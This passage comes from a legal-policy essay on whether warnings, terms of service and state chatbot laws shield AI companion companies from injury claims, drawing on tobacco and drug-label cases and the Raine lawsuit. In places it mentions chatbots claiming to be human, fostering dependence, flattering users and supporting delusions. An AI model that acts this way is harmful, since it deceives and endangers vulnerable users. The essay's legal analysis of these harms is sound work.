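If courts accepted the idea, it would mainly protect drug makers. Under the existing doctrine, the intermediary takes on the duty to warn the patient of the risks, and a doctor who fails to do so can face a malpractice claim. A patient cannot sue software, so the obvious defendant would be the company that runs the chatbot.

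## Does giving a warning protect the company?

A company that has warned its users can argue that the warning was adequate, that the user accepted the risk or misused the chatbot, or that its terms of service limit its liability. If federal law requires a particular label, the company may also argue that the label displaces claims under state law.

### An adequate warning

An adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim only for the risk it describes. A notice that the chatbot is not human addresses the complaint that a company let someone believe a human was typing, but not a complaint about dependence. ChatGPT's reminder to check important information could help OpenAI in a suit over bad medical advice, such as *Winters*, but it would be little use against a user who says the chatbot cut them off from their family.

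A company can also undo its own warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the label on the antibiotic Chloromycetin warned doctors about a fatal blood disorder. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the company liable, because it had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors discounted the danger. If a chatbot insists it is human beneath a notice saying it isn't, a plaintiff has a similar argument. The contradiction may be more damaging than an advertisement, since it comes from the product itself during a conversation.

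### Blaming the user

Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly and voluntarily accepted a danger may recover no damages. In *Risks Not Assumed*, Chamberlain (2026) argues that courts should not apply this doctrine to injuries caused by AI, and notes that many people are not fully aware of the risks. That argument would be weaker for users who had read a specific warning. But a person who has become delusional may no longer be able to judge the risk.

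In many states, a user's carelessness reduces the award instead of ending the case. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and decides a user who ignored a warning was 60 percent responsible. The user would receive $400,000 in California but nothing in New Jersey, which bars recovery by anyone more at fault than the defendants. A warning can therefore shift much of the cost of an injury to the user even if the jury finds the company at fault.

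This defence is weaker against children, because courts generally compare a child's behaviour with that of other children of the same age. A jury might think an adult should have taken a warning about dependence seriously, but expect less of a 14-year-old.

Misuse is a related defence, but the company usually has to show that it could not have foreseen the use. That would be hard to show when someone confides in a chatbot, because people often do. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing that an AI caused the harm by acting on its own, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

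### OpenAI's answer to the Raine complaint

OpenAI relied on several of these arguments in its response to the Raine family in November 2025. Futurism quotes the filing as attributing the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". NBC News reported that the company cited its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk and not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

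OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, says the family's complaint quoted selectively from his chats. That statement does not mention the terms of use.

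The referrals are OpenAI's strongest evidence that it tried to protect the teenager, but they also help his family's case. OpenAI's system referred him to help more than 100 times, so it had repeatedly detected signs of danger, and the family can ask why it kept the conversation going. After that many referrals, another was unlikely to tell him anything new. A jury could conclude that he was sufficiently warned, or that OpenAI had plenty of evidence that its warnings were not working.

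The argument about misuse has a similar weakness. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to people in distress, which suggests that the company expected some users to talk about suicide. The rule requiring a parent's consent is also weak evidence that a parent knew about the risk. No jury appears to have considered any of these arguments as of December 2026.

California is also becoming less willing to accept age rules that companies state but do not enforce. SB 1119 requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for children. Where an app store or operating system cannot supply the age, companies will have to follow standards that the state's attorney general is writing under an earlier social media law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that the proposed standards would not accept a user's own statement of their age or an age limit in the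 terms of service.

### Terms of service

Terms of service are a weak defence against claims for physical injury. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product-liability claim for harm to a person. California law also prevents companies from using a contract to excuse their own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. Even an adult who clicked "I agree" could therefore bring many of the claims in the ChatGPT cases. Children can also usually cancel a contract they made while under age.

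The terms can still help a company by sending disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision usually sets no precedent, or by limiting claims for financial loss. But a company that relies on the terms as a warning may have to argue that the user should have known what was in them. It would be awkward for the company to also argue, as Meta did in *K.G.M.*, that a warning would have made no difference because the plaintiff had not read the terms.

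### The cigarette label

Federal law gave tobacco companies a stronger defence than any contract could. After the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking was a serious health hazard, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have required cigarette packs and advertisements to state that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

Congress passed a law in 1965, before the rule took effect. It required packs to carry only a statement that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which was milder than the label the commission had planned. The law also barred regulators from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any at all in advertisements. Congress wanted to inform smokers, but also to protect the national economy from varied and confusing rules.

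In 1969 Congress changed the cigarette warning to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. Lawyers later disagreed about whether those words covered only statutes and regulations or also lawsuits by injured smokers.

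Rose Cipollone, who started smoking in 1942, was at the center of a lawsuit that tested whether cigarette warnings protect the manufacturer. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the following year. The jury found that one of the makers, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers adequately before 1966. But it found that Cipollone had voluntarily and unreasonably taken a known risk and was 80 percent responsible for her illness, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising.

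In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court decided which claims federal law had displaced, or preempted. The 1965 law blocked only rules made by legislatures and agencies, so it did not affect lawsuits. Under the 1969 law, however, smokers could no longer argue that later advertising or promotion should have included more or clearer warnings, or that advertisements had neutralized the label by playing down the danger. A similar argument about playing down the danger had succeeded against the maker of Chloromycetin.

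Smokers could still bring other claims, over broken promises, lies about important facts and a conspiracy to hide the dangers. The companies also accepted that the law did not generally override a duty under state law to use a demonstrably safer design. Four justices read the 1969 law as blocking only some of the claims. Three would have let all the claims proceed, and two would have blocked them all.

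The ruling did not bring the family any money. An appeals court had already ordered a new trial on several issues, and the family dropped the case later in 1992. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court allowed smokers to sue over allegedly deceptive claims that "light" cigarettes were less harmful. The required label had protected tobacco companies from claims that they should have given a better warning, but not from claims that they had misled people.

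There is better evidence that the text label protected tobacco companies than that it led smokers to quit, since even the trial by Brewer and colleagues did not compare the text label with no label.

### The drug label

A label required by federal law does not always protect the company that uses it. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by the "IV-push" method, and some of it entered an artery. Levine developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm.

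The drug's FDA-approved label warned that an injection into an artery could lead to gangrene and amputation, but it did not specifically warn about IV-push. A jury found that an adequate warning about that method would have prevented the injury, and awarded $7.4 million. The court reduced the award because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Wyeth, the drug's maker. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval, and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. Congress had also left drug makers responsible for their labels at all times. The trial judge had told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules, but that complying did not prove the warning was adequate.

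The freedom to add a better warning was crucial. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs because federal rules required them to use the same labels as the brand-name versions, so they couldn't add the stronger warning that state law demanded.

Chatbot companies are currently in a position more like Wyeth's. Congress does not appear to have required a standard warning on AI companions, and state laws on companion chatbots don't stop a company from adding more information. For example, a company that displays New York's identity notice can also warn about dependence. Preemption concerns conflicts between federal and state law, so a state's notice requirement cannot preempt that state's injury claims, though its legislature could choose to limit them.

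A future federal law could change this. If Congress required an identity notice and included a preemption clause like the one in the 1969 cigarette law, companies might avoid claims that they should have warned about delusions. They would have far less protection if the law preserved state claims. How the law handles preemption could affect injured users more than the notice itself.

### What happens if a company follows the chatbot laws?

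Several state laws let people sue a company that breaks the rules. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes this as a change from earlier AI laws, which mostly relied on state attorneys general for enforcement. The table compares the main remedies in four laws. The entry for SB 1119 is based on a California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed.

| Law | Who can sue | Main remedies |
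|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 | Public officials, or a child who suffers actual harm | Penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; damages for the child |
| Washington HB 2225 | Injured people | Actual damages, plus a discretionary increase capped at $25,000 |
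| New York's 2025 law | The attorney general | Civil penalties |

The figures for Washington come from Mondaq. Oregon also lets individuals sue, but legal summaries differ on whether it provides statutory damages, which are amounts fixed by law. Orrick lists Oregon among the states that do, while the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists California and Washington instead.

An injured user will find it harder to win damages for a missing notice if there is little evidence that the notice works. SB 243 requires an injury that resulted from the violation, so a company could cite the banner trial's null result for the identity notice and argue that leaving it out had harmed no one. Public officials may be able to seek penalties without having to prove such harm.

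SB 1119's right to sue may cover the more useful protections. According to a California Senate press release, families can sue over violations involving crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and harmful outputs. The release does not list the notice telling a child that the chatbot is an AI.

SB 243 has no safe harbour, which is a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. The California Legislature wrote that the law's duties are "cumulative" to those under other laws and do not relieve companies of any of them. The analysis of SB 1119 describes a similar provision. A company that complied with both laws could still face claims for negligence, defective design or failure to warn about a danger that neither law mentions.

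Compliance can still help the company at trial. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a product that breaks a safety law is defective with respect to the risk the law was meant to reduce. If the product complies, a jury may consider that in the company's favour but can still find the product defective. Colorado's product-liability law is more favourable to companies because it presumes that a product is not defective if it met the applicable government standards, although a plaintiff can rebut this. A chatbot company might try to use that presumption after Colorado's companion law takes effect in 2027.

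### A warning does not replace a safer design

The most important limit on all these defences is that a plaintiff can challenge the chatbot's design instead of its warnings. Comment j of the *Restatement (Second)* had seemed to protect companies from this by saying that a product was not defective if it carried a warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The *Restatement (Third)* rejected that approach in comment l to section 2. A company generally has to remove a danger through design if it reasonably can and a warning would leave a significant risk. The comment says that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have little motivation to comply.

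The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to fit it to a slightly larger wheel. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. Martinez ignored it, but the court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective because a safer design was available.

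The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases, including *Raine*, use the same strategy. In *Garcia*, the mother claimed that Character.AI could have prevented her son's death by limiting the app to adults, displaying conspicuous warnings or making its characters seem less human, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). The judge let both the design and warning claims go forward. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents propose that ChatGPT should refuse or end conversations about self-harm and do more to get users help in a crisis.

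Plaintiffs still have to show that a safer design was reasonable. Ending every conversation about suicide could cut off someone who was using the chatbot to find help, and a companion that never discussed feelings would be useless to many of its customers. Plaintiffs could more easily justify a design that made the chatbot less likely to flatter users or support delusions.

OpenAI has reported large reductions in unsatisfactory responses to people in distress, which suggests that some improvements were technically possible. The family of someone harmed before those improvements might cite them as evidence that the chatbot could have been designed more safely. California generally excludes evidence of later safety improvements when a plaintiff uses it to prove negligence, so that companies aren't punished for fixing a problem. But the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict-liability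 cases.

The rule about design also affects which precautions a company chooses. In an invented example, a chatbot would injure 100 people if the company did nothing, and each successful claim costs $1 million. A warning costs $100,000 and prevents 10 injuries. A redesign costs $30 million and prevents 80. Every injured person wins their claim unless the law treats the warning as a complete defence.

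| Company's choice | Injuries | Cost if a warning ends all claims | Cost if it does not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Add a warning | 90 | $0.1 million | $90.1 million |
| Redesign the chatbot | 20 | $50 million | $50 million |

If the warning is a complete defence, it is by far the cheapest option for the company, even though 90 people are still injured. If it isn't, the company saves about $40 million by choosing the redesign. Real companies cannot estimate injuries or court awards so precisely, and many injured people never sue. Both facts make a redesign less attractive than it looks in the table.

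### Can disclosure make a company behave worse?

A warning may also affect the people who give it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and others if they were high.

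Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average of about $16. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the person they advised didn't know about the payment, and about $24 when that person did. People who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were less accurate than those of people who didn't know.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice. They may also have felt entitled to give biased advice once the other person had been warned, an effect called moral licence. Designers at a chatbot company could likewise decide that a flattering chatbot is acceptable because a banner tells users to expect flattery.

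Nobody appears to have tested this at a chatbot company. A large firm differs from a student giving advice about coins because its lawyers may insist on caution and its designers do not speak to each user. Comparing chatbots' sycophancy before and after their makers added warnings would provide some evidence, though other changes to the models would make the results harder to interpret.

Disclosure can also improve behaviour when people can avoid what they would have to disclose. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to reject it when accepting it meant disclosing it, apparently because they didn't want to seem biased.

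A law could require any chatbot that fails a sycophancy test to carry the notice "This chatbot often agrees with users who are wrong." Companies would then have a reason to make their chatbots less sycophantic. A notice that the chatbot is an AI doesn't give them a similar reason to improve it, because an improved chatbot is still an AI and would still need the notice.

### The case for and against required disclosure

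Howard Latin, a law professor, argued in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994) that courts expected too much of people. Consumers encounter more warnings than they can read or remember, and even careful people have lapses of attention. He therefore opposed letting companies use a well-written warning to excuse a product they could have made safer. Research on habituation supports this view, as does the finding that people can understand a warning about sycophancy and still be swayed.

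*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues more broadly that required disclosures rarely achieve their goals. They work only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read and use it. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosures anyway because they cost governments little and provoke less opposition than stronger rules. A notice can make a problem seem solved and so delay a more effective law.

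The chatbot laws provide mixed support for that last concern. Most began with identity notices, but California and New York added restrictions within about a year. The notices did not prevent stronger action in those states and may have made it easier by establishing chatbots as a proper subject for regulation. However, this sequence can't show what the states would have done without the notices.

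Defenders of a duty to warn can point to benefits that remain even if users ignore the warning. A company has to investigate a risk before it can describe it, so the threat of liability gives it a reason to study its users. A warning can reach a parent who would never see the conversations. It can also create a record of what the company knew and when, which may help someone injured later prove a claim.

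Disclosure can also lead companies to change their products. A 2019 meta-analysis of food labels by Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling was associated with about 64 percent less artificial trans fat in products, a much larger change than in most of what consumers ate. Companies could replace the fat more easily than shoppers could change their habits. A chatbot company might likewise find it easier to reduce sycophancy than to teach millions of people to resist it, but it would need a reliable measure of sycophancy before it could put a figure on a label.

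Lawsuits may have a similar effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced plans to let adult users name a trusted contact who would be notified if the user might need support. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused these changes, since the company also faced pressure from the public and lawmakers.

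These benefits are strongest for warnings about specific risks. A company can tell users that they are talking to an AI without learning anything about how the chatbot affects them. Lawmakers can also require research and reporting without requiring a user notice. SB 1119, for example, requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new chatbot for children, and it also requires independent audits.

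SB 243 also requires companies, from July 2027, to tell California each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish data from the reports. The figures could show which services detect the most users in danger, although a high number might mean either more distressed users or better detection. Companies will not have to report whether anyone sought help after a referral.
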